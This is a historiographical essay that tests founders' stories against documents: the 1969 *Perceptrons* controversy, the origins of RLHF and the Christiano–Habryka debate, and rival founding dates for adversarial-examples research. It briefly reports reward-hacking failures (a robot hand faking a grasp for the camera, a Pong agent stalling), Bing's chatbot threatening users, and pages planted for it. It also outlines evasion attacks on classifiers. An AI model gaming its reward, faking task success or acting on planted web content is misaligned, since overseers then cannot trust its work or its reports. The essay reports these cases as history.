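The dispute over perceptrons concerns a field's collapse and revival. In July 1958 the US Navy's research office presented the perceptron, a machine designed by Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell that learned to sort simple images. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The perceptron was an early neural network, a system of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. The rival approach was symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules.

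In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two supporters of symbolic AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what perceptrons, an early type of neural network, could not do. Many people in AI came to believe that researchers had given up neural networks because the book had proved the approach hopeless. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, calls this the official history. He argues that it was a product of the rise of symbolic AI and helped to legitimise it, and that people rewrote this history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

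Most of his evidence is in his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991). He interviewed about forty people, mostly in the autumn of 1989, including Minsky, Papert, their opponents and two former officials of the Navy's research office. He also exchanged letters with a few others and read the technical papers of the 1950s and 1960s.

The simplest way to check the official history is to look at what Minsky and Papert proved. Their theorems concern perceptrons with only one layer of adjustable connections. Consider a unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies the first by a weight *a* and the second by a weight *b*, adds the results and fires if the sum is greater than a threshold *t*. Suppose it should fire only when exactly one input is 1. To fire for the first input alone, it needs *a* > *t*, and for the second alone it needs *b* > *t*.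 To avoid firing when both inputs are 0, it needs a threshold of at least 0. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least as large as *t*, so any weights that meet these conditions also make the unit fire when both inputs are 1.

An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are 1, and then it suppresses the output. Neural network researchers already knew this in the early 1960s, but they lacked a good way to train a network with several adjustable layers.

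Minsky and Papert also studied larger tasks, such as deciding whether an image contains an odd or even number of black points. They showed that a single-layer perceptron can do this only if at least one of its internal units receives input from every point in the image, which defeats the purpose of dividing the work among many simple units. They proved no such limit for networks with more layers. Their "intuitive judgement" was that extending the perceptron to more layers would be "sterile", and they called it an important research problem to find out whether they were right. Anyone who cited the book as a proof against all neural networks overstated what Minsky and Papert had shown.

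*Perceptrons* described limits that the researchers it criticized already knew about. In 1962 Rosenblatt had published a list of fifteen unsolved problems with perceptrons, including how to train the earlier layers of a network and how to tell a figure from its background. David Block, a mathematician who worked with him, reviewed the book in 1970 and objected that Minsky and Papert had treated a first step as if it were the finished work. On the problem of telling odd from even, he pointed out that people can't tell at a glance how many dots make up a newspaper photograph either, and Rosenblatt was trying to model people.

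The dates do not fit a sudden collapse in 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had been moving to signal processing, for uses such as antennas, since the mid-1960s. The group at the Stanford Research Institute lost its funding for neural networks in 1966 and switched to symbolic AI. Of the three main American projects, only Rosenblatt's was still working on perceptrons when the book came out.

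The official history was useful to the winners. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, listed the lack of specific competing theories of intelligence as evidence for their own. Olazaran traces this lack to the defeat of neural networks a few years earlier. If he is right, Newell and Simon were citing a result of their side's victory as evidence for their theory.

### How Minsky and Papert's accounts changed

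While neural networks were out of favour, Minsky was happy to take responsibility for their decline. In a *New Yorker* profile in 1981, he said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 but "our book put a stop to those". He added that ten years had passed without another significant paper on the subject, because he and Papert had solved all the easy problems and left nothing for students to do.

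In 1988, when neural networks were popular again, Papert wrote that people in AI had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, and that more than half of it reported findings in the perceptron's favour. Minsky regretted the book's chilling effect that year, according to a conference report. This resembles the inventor who plays down an influence she used to claim once it brings her blame instead of credit, except that Papert and Minsky may not have agreed in 1981.

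Papert's account was not simply self-serving either, since he admitted in 1988 that there had been "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and that part of the motive was to stop money going to neural networks. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the website The Daily Papert, he warns readers that he is not a neutral observer, because the standard history of the neural network revival gives him a part in a romantic story. He then tells that history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*, in The Scientist, repeated his tale as a short history of the field.

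Minsky's estimate of the amount of perceptron research also grew. In the 1969 book, he and Papert wrote that perhaps as many as a hundred groups were working on perceptrons. When Olazaran interviewed him twenty years later, he described a great wave of research in the early 1960s, with maybe thousands of projects. The larger figure makes the field's later decline look greater. Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan all worked on neural networks in the 1970s, during the ten years Minsky described as empty, though mostly outside the main centres of AI.

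### Objections to Olazaran's argument

Minsky and Papert's criticism could have hurt perceptron research long before 1969, in which case the official history's central claim could still be right, but with an earlier date. Minsky had published objections to perceptrons in 1961 and argued with Rosenblatt at conferences, and several of Olazaran's interviewees told him that the book's main arguments were well known by the mid-1960s. Olazaran accepts that the arguments contributed to the crisis, but thinks they did so as part of a struggle over money and authority, not by settling the question.

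If Minsky and Papert started their study after the perceptron projects were failing, they were explaining the failure, not causing it. Minsky told Olazaran that he and Papert took up the subject when people were getting worried, around 1965. Olazaran puts the start at about 1963, when Papert came to MIT and the perceptron groups were still busy. A dated draft or grant proposal would be better evidence of the start date than Minsky's or Papert's memory of his intentions.

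There may also have been good technical reasons to give up. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Navy's research office, told Olazaran that building a large machine in the 1960s would have been pointless. He said Rosenblatt's device worked in a simple way but did not seem to have any future. Neural networks revived once researchers had a practical way to train several layers and much cheaper computers, and in the 1960s they had neither. But Paul Werbos developed a similar training method in the 1970s and met considerable resistance when he proposed it for neural networks. The field's bad reputation probably delayed the solution to its worst problem, though nobody can say by how long.

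Olazaran's theory makes it hard to count technical reasons as causes. He belongs to a school of sociology which holds that scientific evidence can always, in principle, be interpreted in more than one way, so evidence alone never ends a controversy. He writes that the winning side's technical superiority is a result of how the dispute ended, and so can't be the cause. This was his starting assumption, not a finding from his interviews. A reader can accept his evidence that people exaggerated what the book proved and still think that researchers abandoned neural networks mainly because the machines did not work well.

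He also relied on the kind of evidence he was criticising. Rosenblatt had died in a boating accident in 1971 and Block was dead too, so Minsky and Papert could tell him about the quarrel but their chief opponents could not. Most of the survivors spoke more than twenty years after the events, during a boom in neural networks. Widrow told him that when he first saw *Perceptrons* he thought it was good mathematics, but that the limits it proved were pretty much irrelevant because his own group's networks were already far more sophisticated. Widrow may have thought so in 1969, but the boom had made this much more comfortable to say by 1989.

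The accounts conflict even on money, a subject on which participants should be good witnesses. Marvin Denicoff, another official from the Navy's research office, told Olazaran that the office had around 40,000 or 50,000 dollars to give to a project. Rosenblatt never attracted the hundreds of thousands that the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could offer, and his attempts to raise more were failing well before the book appeared. But Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, said at a memorial tribute in July 1971 that Rosenblatt had until recently received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants. O'Brien blamed the loss on the Mansfield Amendment, a rule in the 1970 defence budget that limited the Pentagon to research with a direct military use.

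O'Brien spoke much closer to the events, but at a memorial, where people tend to be generous about the dead man's success and blame outside causes for his troubles. Denicoff knew the budgets but was recalling them two decades later, and he did not blame his own office for stopping the work. So the participants probably remembered correctly that the Navy paid Rosenblatt and that his money ran short. A historian would need the grant files to find out how much, when and why.

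### Why these cases can't give an error rate

Heilbron and Kuhn called errors like Bohr's typical, but they did not count them. They noticed such errors because they had prepared so thoroughly that they sometimes knew more about a physicist's early papers than he did. They asked most insistently where they already suspected something. Forman picked a famous story that he thought was wrong. Olazaran chose neural networks because, he wrote, a dispute in which the losing side later came back would be especially interesting for a sociologist.

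Historians have little reason to publish an article showing that a founder remembered everything correctly. Suppose they check the founding stories of fifty fields and forty hold up. If only the other ten lead to papers, someone who reads those papers will find founders wrong every time, although the true rate is one in five. The cases of the physicists, the crystallographers and the perceptron researchers therefore can't show how often founders make mistakes, only what kinds they make, such as forgetting dead ends, presenting a lucky result as planned, or overstating or understating their influence to suit the times.

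Somebody could measure this with Kuhn's archive by drawing statements at random from the interviews, looking for letters or notebooks that bear on each one, and reporting both the statements that turned out to be right and those that were wrong. They would still have to leave out statements on which no document survives, such as those about what Ewald and Laue said on their walk, and these might contain more errors than the rest or fewer. If nobody had found Bohr's papers from 1912, historians might still be quoting his denial as the best evidence of how he worked.

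## Learning from human preferences: the accounts and the records

Anyone who wants to check how RLHF began has an easier job than Kuhn's team had. The researchers who developed it put blog posts, slides and announcements online while they worked, and can still answer questions about them.

Paul Christiano gave the fullest account in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which he published in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF. He wrote it as a defence, because some people who feared an AI catastrophe thought that he and his colleagues had brought the danger closer by making AI more profitable.

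### Christiano's account

Christiano says he first wrote about the subject in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to make an AI system do what people want was to have people judge its actions and train it on their judgements. He expected this to fail once the actions became too hard to judge. He wanted to study remedies such as iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people judge a more capable system. But most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, and nobody could test the remedies until the basic method worked.

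When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered demonstrating the method with computer-generated judgements. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that judgements from real people would be more convincing. After that project succeeded, Christiano wanted to use the method on language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, and hoped to finish by mid-2018. His colleague Alec Radford helped him build a prototype in 2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up.

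Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a bigger team in 2018 and finished a first language project in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Christiano took over the team, improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products, and left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

This is mostly a claim about motive. Christiano does not say he was first, and he thinks others would have developed RLHF without him.

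### Evidence of the motive

Christiano's concern with safety was on record well before the project. An index page for *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, last edited on 2 February 2016, says the blog is about designing "safe, efficient AI systems" and acknowledges a grant from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks. "AI control" was his term for getting AI systems to do what people want. The page shows that he was writing about safety at least eleven months before he started full-time at OpenAI, though it doesn't prove that he began writing about it in 2015.

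He described most of the later method in *Efficient feedback*, an early post that the website Arbital reproduces without a date. His description included a second program that would learn to predict people's ratings of a question-answering system and help train that system. He also considered asking people to compare answers instead of scoring them, and consulting them only on the most informative cases. He probably wrote the post before the 2017 project, since he treated the method as untried and suspected that making it work would be "both challenging and informative".

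The post also supports his claim that RLHF was a step towards something harder. In it, he complained that the cost of human feedback was already a serious obstacle to experiments on AI control, and said that cheaper feedback would let researchers begin them. This is evidence that he didn't think of the reason only later, as an excuse for having helped the industry. His main example was a system that answers questions in ordinary language, so he was probably interested in language from the start, although the 2017 project used robots and games.

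In January 2017, while still at the University of California, Berkeley, he gave a similar reason in the slides for a talk, *Scalable AI control*. He wanted to produce safe versions of whatever AI systems worked best, at nearly the same cost. Otherwise, he warned, people would have an incentive to "skimp" on safety.

The project itself was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model, a neural network, gave a score to each moment in a clip. If the scores in clip A add up to *a* and those in clip B to *b*, the model predicts that the person will choose A with this probability:

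*e*<sup>*a*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*a*</sup> + *e*<sup>*b*</sup>)

With totals of 3 and 2, the result is 73 percent. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the prediction to 71 percent. They adjusted the reward model until its predictions fitted people's choices as well as possible, while training the robot or player to earn high scores from it.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' real scores. The Atari results were mixed, and the system never got past the first level of Qbert with human feedback. But the method was cheap. Five hours of human judgements for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. That answered the objection Christiano remembers hearing from other researchers.

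Christiano and colleagues gave both practical and safety reasons for the work. They wanted to train machines for tasks whose goals are hard to write down, such as cleaning a table, and to let people without technical skills teach them. They connected this difficulty to recent fears that AI systems would pursue the wrong goals, and cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. So their safety concerns included catastrophe as well as unreliable products.

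Both companies emphasized safety when they announced the work. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes it as a step towards safe AI and as typical of its safety team's work. Leike, Martic and Legg's *Learning through human feedback* (2017) introduces it as the first result of a collaboration on technical AI safety. Companies benefit from looking responsible, so these announcements alone would be weak evidence. Christiano's early posts are better evidence, because he wrote them for a small audience before he had a successful experiment to promote.

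The announcements also describe failures of the kind he says he wanted to study. OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Leike and colleagues described a Pong player that kept the ball going back and forth instead of trying to win, after people stopped giving it feedback too early. So in June 2017 the researchers were already building RLHF systems and learning from them how the method goes wrong.

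Later statements from before ChatGPT fit the same story. In a 2018 interview, Christiano said part of his job at OpenAI was working out what people would need to build safe AI five, ten or twenty years later. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), written by DeepMind researchers including the three who had worked on the 2017 project, made learning from feedback the first part of a plan for building AI that does what its users intend. Introducing Christiano on a podcast that came out in December, Filan (2021) said Christiano had gone to OpenAI to research alignment, which is making AI do what people intend, and had ended up running its language model alignment team.

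The claim that Christiano worked on RLHF because of safety is therefore about as well supported as a claim about motive can be. The claim also holds for the two safety teams as groups, though we can't tell from the announcements what motivated each of the paper's six authors. Some parts of his account remain uncorroborated. The paper includes experiments with both real and computer-generated judgements, which is consistent with his memory of Amodei's advice but doesn't establish who suggested what. He also calls the project "surprisingly successful", but we would need a forecast from early 2017 to know how surprised he was.

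His two accounts of the language work date it differently. He told TIME that it happened alongside or slightly before GPT-1, the first large language model in OpenAI's GPT series, but in his own post he places it alongside GPT-2, the next one. The first account may refer to the 2017 prototype and the second to the work of Irving's team, in which case both are right. The post is more useful to a historian because in it he names his colleagues, gives dates, and admits that his schedule was about two and a half times too optimistic.

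### Learning from people before 2017

Interviewers who say Christiano invented RLHF give him more credit than he and his coauthors claimed. In the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues described a long line of work on learning from people's ratings or rankings, and wrote that their algorithm took the same basic approach as papers by Riad Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014.

Akrour's team had asked people to compare an agent's whole attempts at a task, and used the answers to estimate what people wanted. The team could assume that what people wanted depended in a simple way on a few hand-coded features, because its agents moved in at most four independent ways or chose among a small number of situations. In the 2017 project, the robots had dozens of joints, and the researchers coded no features for the games. By showing people short clips, the researchers collected about a hundred times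 as many comparisons as Akrour's team with less than ten times as much human effort.

Others had come close. In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, a system in which a person watches an agent and rewards or punishes it as it acts. TAMER learns to predict these rewards, as RLHF does, but Christiano and colleagues noted that Knox and Stone had used it only in much simpler settings, where the agent could learn quickly. In 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli proposed learning from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, but they tested this on computer-generated judgements.

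In 2013 Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz published a preliminary survey of preference-based reinforcement learning, the name for work like Akrour's. That was two years before Christiano says he first wrote about the subject.

The titles of these early papers suggest ordinary engineering aims. Patrick Pilarski and colleagues had people train the controller of an artificial limb in 2011. Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues applied preference learning to dialogue systems in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT. Others used people's preferences to design animations, pictures and the behaviour of Super Mario. A title is weak evidence of motive, and some of these researchers may have privately worried about AI catastrophe. But a practical problem was clearly reason enough to think of learning from preferences, so the idea does better on the different-motive test than many others.

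"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) claims to give the first evidence that learning from human comparisons could work affordably with the most advanced reinforcement learning of the time. It does not claim to have invented learning from human comparisons, and such a claim would be false. The narrower claim is consistent with the earlier work the paper describes, and one older demonstration on the same scale would refute it.

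### Whether RLHF was a reason for large language models

Some of Christiano's former colleagues have made the bolder claim that they built larger language models so that RLHF would work on them. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models were not smart enough for it.

By the speakers' own account, "the whole reason" was an exaggeration. One of them had just said that they were excited about language models because the models would have to understand people's unspoken knowledge. Chris Olah then added, and Amodei agreed, that the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI worked on scaling partly to forecast progress in AI, so that others would take the team and its worries seriously.

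The evidence from before 2020 supports a weaker version. In his post *Efficient feedback*, Christiano already wanted to train a system on people's judgements of its answers in ordinary language. But the 2017 paper contains no experiments on language, so the post doesn't show that anyone then planned to build a larger model for this. Christiano recalls that the 2017 prototype was not good enough, and that Irving's team had to build a lot of infrastructure for large language models while others at OpenAI were working on GPT-2. His recollection fits Amodei's explanation, and he did not help found Anthropic, but it dates from 2023. Better evidence would be a planning document from 2018 or 2019 in which somebody argues for a larger model because RLHF needs one.

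Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* gives another reason for building GPT-3. It says that the team's discovery of scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its size and training data increase, justified the effort "in part". Nick Joseph of Anthropic told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the work on scaling laws "somewhat led to GPT-3". Neither statement rules out RLHF as a further reason, but both are more cautious than Amodei's.

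Anthropic sells large models, so its founders help the company by saying that it built up this expertise for safety. But to people who think large models are dangerous, this is an admission that safety researchers helped create the danger. Christiano wrote that the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped train language models, not that they had developed RLHF. The founders were speaking in a company video, so they probably had the flattering interpretation in mind.

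RLHF was most likely one of several reasons one team at OpenAI wanted larger models, but it can't explain where such models came from. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's post pointed out that ordinary language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the kind of neural network these models use, and that Radford's method of training it on large amounts of text had nothing to do with alignment.

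### What ChatGPT owed to RLHF

RLHF had existed in its modern form for more than five years when ChatGPT made it famous. In notes from January 2021, one reader of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* called the paper important but easy to underestimate. The reader had at first skipped it, because relying on human feedback seemed like a step backwards from machines that teach themselves, but came to appreciate it while thinking about how to give AI the right goals. Concern about safety therefore won over at least one person before ChatGPT, but this one case doesn't show that such concern made the field take off.

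OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In a reply to Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and probably accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. If he was right, the technique the safety researchers supplied was the main reason ChatGPT became the most successful AI product up to that time.

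Christiano disagreed. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with ordinary users and made it easy for them to try, and because few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He believed supervised learning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. In supervised learning, a model imitates examples that people have written or selected, without a reward model.

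Two models that OpenAI had released to software developers allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained the first, text-davinci-002, to imitate whichever of its own outputs people had rated highest. It trained the second, text-davinci-003, with a reward model, and released it only days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second model was a real but modest improvement on the first. Two people in the discussion who knew the models well thought the earlier step, from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, had made a much bigger difference. Another participant had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

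This comparison may be unfair to RLHF in two ways. Some researchers count training on highly rated outputs as a form of RLHF, and by that definition, both models had it. And people mostly compared ordinary answers, while a company that releases a chatbot to millions of users cares about the worst ones. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data, which could have made RLHF look better or worse than it was.

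In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. The chatbot, also known as Sydney, insulted and threatened some users, and Habryka saw it as a natural experiment. Relying on another commenter's guesses, he thought that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method instead of RLHF. He called the result "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had made the difference in whether a company could sell the product.

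Christiano replied that Microsoft had trained Bing's chatbot badly. It repeated itself a lot, whereas text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither was trained with RLHF as he used the term. Bing's chatbot also searched the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. It therefore differed from ChatGPT in its training data and web access, and perhaps in its training method. The comparison would be much more informative if someone had released two versions of the same model, trained on the same data with and without RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but offered to bet that the chatbot would still make far worse mistakes than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with supervised learning alone.

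Both may be partly right. Another commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve good answers but is more useful for preventing bad ones. That would explain why people who tested the models on everyday tasks saw a small difference, and why a company afraid of bad publicity might see a large one.

The evidence supports counting safety research as a cause of the take-off. Safety researchers developed RLHF at OpenAI, some of Christiano's team began applying it to products, and one of those products became famous. But other companies had the strongest reason to adopt RLHF after ChatGPT showed that a chatbot could attract a huge audience, and they could want a chatbot of their own without worrying about safety. Christiano and Habryka were also arguing about products and investment, not about why researchers took up the subject. Settling that question would require counting papers on RLHF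 before and after November 2022 and finding out why researchers wrote them.

### Whether RLHF would have come anyway

Habryka thought nobody else was about to develop RLHF. He argued that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF system. He left out Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI.

He understated the interval by a year. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, two and a half years before it released ChatGPT. The mistake weakened his own case, since other laboratories had that extra year to develop RLHF. But the interval should be counted from when those laboratories had a reason to try. OpenAI did not publish its results from training GPT-3 to follow instructions with RLHF until early 2022, which left other laboratories only about ten months to respond before ChatGPT.

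The effect of these dates is easy to calculate. Suppose that the chance of another laboratory building an RLHF system was either 10 percent a year, in which case OpenAI's work mattered a lot, or 50 percent a year, in which case it mattered much less. The longer nobody did so, the more likely the lower figure becomes:

| Time without another laboratory's system | Chance of this at 10 percent a year | Chance of this at 50 percent a year | How many times likelier at 10 percent |
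|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months, from early 2022 | 92 percent | 56 percent | 1.6 |
| 1.5 years, as Habryka said | 85 percent | 35 percent | 2.4 |
| 2.5 years, from GPT-3's release | 77 percent | 18 percent | 4.3 |

Even the last row is only moderate evidence for Habryka. Christiano also responded to it, arguing that his team had worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially and that others would have done so once it did. If he is right, the chance of others taking up RLHF in any given year was low before ChatGPT but would have risen as soon as any company began to make money from chatbots, so their inactivity in the early years is weak evidence about what they would have done later.

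Habryka's premise was also not quite true. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, DeepMind published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained partly with RLHF. But Irving was a co-author, and Habryka had told Christiano that he would be more impressed by teams with no direct connection to Christiano's work.

### People who moved between laboratories

One way to check whether other laboratories developed RLHF independently is to see where their staff had worked before. By that test, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were not independent of each other:

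| Researcher | Early work on RLHF | Later move |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Christiano's manager at OpenAI and coauthor of the 2017 paper | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | Coauthor of the 2017 paper at OpenAI | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Irving | Started OpenAI's larger language team in 2018 | Left for DeepMind |
| Jan Leike | Coauthor of the 2017 paper at DeepMind | Took over Christiano's old team at OpenAI in 2021 |

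This doesn't prove that DeepMind would have done nothing without Irving. Three of its researchers had worked on the 2017 project before he arrived, and Leike had co-written a 2016 workshop paper about agents that are penalized for observing their rewards. DeepMind may have hired Irving because it wanted to do this kind of research, and might otherwise have hired somebody else. But all three researchers were on DeepMind's safety team. If nobody at either company had worried about safety, DeepMind probably wouldn't have done its early RLHF work either.

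Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as someone who would have developed RLHF anyway. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, and according to Christiano he had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success and would have done so without RLHF. Christiano thought Schulman would then obviously have tried RLHF or something just as good. Habryka answered that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have refused if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up the industry. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

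The reference list of the 2017 paper gives both Christiano and Habryka some support. The researchers trained their simulated robots with an algorithm that Schulman and others had published in 2015, so he certainly had the skills. He was also one of the six authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, along with Amodei, Olah and Christiano. But Anthropic's founders recall that paper as almost a political project, for which they wanted credible authors from several institutions. Schulman's name on it shows that he was willing to publicly support safety research, but not that he would have given up RLHF for its sake. Christiano and Habryka were both guessing what Schulman would have done in a situation that never arose.

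The 2017 paper contains better evidence for Christiano's view. Its authors wrote that they were following a recent trend of applying reward-learning methods to large neural networks, citing several examples from 2016 and 2017. They also thanked Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who had published their own paper on learning rewards from scores a year earlier, for reading drafts, so people close to the project had the relevant knowledge. Scientists usually gain by making their work look unusual, and in 2017 nobody was blaming these authors for ChatGPT, so they had little reason to exaggerate the trend.

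### Two memories of the same conversations

Christiano and Habryka discussed RLHF before ChatGPT came out, and they describe those discussions differently. Habryka recalled that Christiano had thought RLHF very unlikely to have as large a commercial effect as it later did. He said Christiano had reasoned that if the lack of RLHF were holding back sales, people who wanted to make AI more capable would already be working on it. Habryka also remembered other safety researchers telling him that their work on RLHF mattered because it might not happen without them. Christiano replied that he had always believed somebody would develop RLHF eventually.

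These recollections are compatible, because someone can believe that a method is sure to arrive and also that it won't make much money soon. The other researchers may have meant only that RLHF would come later without them. Christiano makes the same point in defending his work: he thought doing it early was valuable because researchers could then start on harder problems sooner.

Habryka conceded that he might be misremembering and suggested checking their old comments, since some of the discussion had been online. That would be a better test than asking either of them again. Each remembers the past in a way that suits his present argument, as one would expect from the experiments on memory, but this could also be because each was right.

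### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

In a footnote he later added to his post, Christiano estimated how much he had sped up AI. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating progress, but not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days, but he called both wild guesses and probably derived the second from the first.

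He says he wrote the footnote long after the post, in reaction to how Habryka and others had interpreted it. Some of his readers on the forum thought that speeding up AI was one of the worst things a safety researcher could do, so he had an obvious reason to give low figures.

Christiano was less modest about the benefits, writing in the post that early work on RLHF had significant value and helped researchers tackle more fundamental problems. If RLHF would soon have come anyway, his team brought the benefits forward by no more time than the harms. He does have a reason to treat the two differently. Safety researchers are a small part of a large field, so the same work can help their subject a great deal and AI as a whole very little. But he didn't quantify the benefits, so readers can't compare them with the harms.

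One of his admissions deserves more trust because it is specific and weakens his main justification for working on RLHF so early. He wrote that he had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, to start working on fairly small language models, and that he had been wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He said the most compelling argument against his work's value was that, given this error, he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and studied something else in the meantime.

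The disagreement about harm also shrank once the two men defined what they were measuring. Habryka had said that ChatGPT was worth about 10 billion dollars of extra investment in AI, and Christiano called this unreasonable. But Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at 200 to 500 billion dollars in 2023. Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AI as capable as people closer by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. These estimates concern the release of ChatGPT, so they can't be compared directly with the few days in the footnote.

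Christiano is probably right that RLHF would have been developed without the safety researchers of 2017, but Habryka has a fair case that it would have come later. Researchers had been training systems on human preferences for years for practical reasons, and others were already applying similar methods to large neural networks. But every early team known to have used RLHF on large language models had links to those safety researchers. Without them, companies might have relied on supervised learning for some years before anyone tried a reward model, though nobody has good evidence of how many.

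## Adversarial robustness: rival dates and rival motives

Researchers who study adversarial robustness disagree about the decade in which their field began. One founding story starts in December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks* online. They altered photographs that a deep neural network had classified correctly, changing the pixels so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, and the network then labelled every picture in one set an ostrich. They also coined the term "adversarial examples". In a test on handwritten digits, a network still classified 51 percent correctly after they added so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits, but much smaller changes chosen to mislead the network reduced its accuracy to zero.

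The other story starts in computer security. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to research on spam filters in 2004, followed by a 2007 workshop at a major machine-learning conference and their own group's 2013 attack on programs that detect malicious files. They reject the 2014 starting date that they find implied in a growing number of papers.

Both stories come from participants. Biggio and Roli have an interest in an early date, and Ian Goodfellow, who has told the deep-learning story in lectures, was one of Szegedy's coauthors. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) accept the 2004 date in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, but they cite Biggio and Roli for it, so they don't independently confirm it. The early papers are a better check.

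### Who was first

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied a spam filter that gives each word in a message a score and blocks the message if the total is too high. Their paper, *Adversarial Classification*, works out how a spammer could get a message through at the lowest cost. Suppose a message must lose 5 points. Misspelling one word would remove 4 points at a cost of 2. The spammer could also add two words with negative scores, one removing 3 points and the other 2, at a cost of 1 each. The spammer should add both, which removes 5 points at a total cost of 2.

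Szegedy's group solved a problem of the same form nine years later. They looked for the smallest change *r* to an image *x* that would make the network *f* give a chosen wrong label *l*, or in symbols:

minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues limited how much an attacker could change a malicious file and tried to make it look as harmless as possible within that limit. They used the gradient to find which small changes would lower the classifier's score for maliciousness fastest, and repeated this step by step. The method worked on nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks, whereas earlier attacks had covered only simpler kinds.

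The 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues contradicts some priority claims. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), Biggio's procedure was the first to show that learning algorithms are vulnerable to optimisation-based attacks, which search systematically for the best change. Dalvi and colleagues had already shown this for spam filters. In *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) distinguish adversarial examples from the early literature by the wish to keep the change as small as possible, but Dalvi's spammer also wanted the cheapest change.

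Each group was first at something narrower:

| What counts as the discovery | Earliest of these papers |
|---|---|
| The cheapest change that gets spam past a simple filter | Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 |
| An attack that follows the gradient of a nonlinear classifier | Biggio and colleagues, 2013 |
| A barely visible change that fools a deep image network | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 |

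The claim that research on fooling machine learning began with deep networks is therefore false. The practice began even before the 2004 research, in which Dalvi and colleagues were responding to spammers who already put innocent words in their messages. Biggio and Roli mention still earlier work in which researchers fooled fingerprint readers with plastic fingers.

Checking these dates on arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their papers, gives the wrong order. Biggio's group published its attack in 2013 but didn't post it there until August 2017, almost four years after Szegedy's paper.

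### Goodfellow's testimony and the 2012 email

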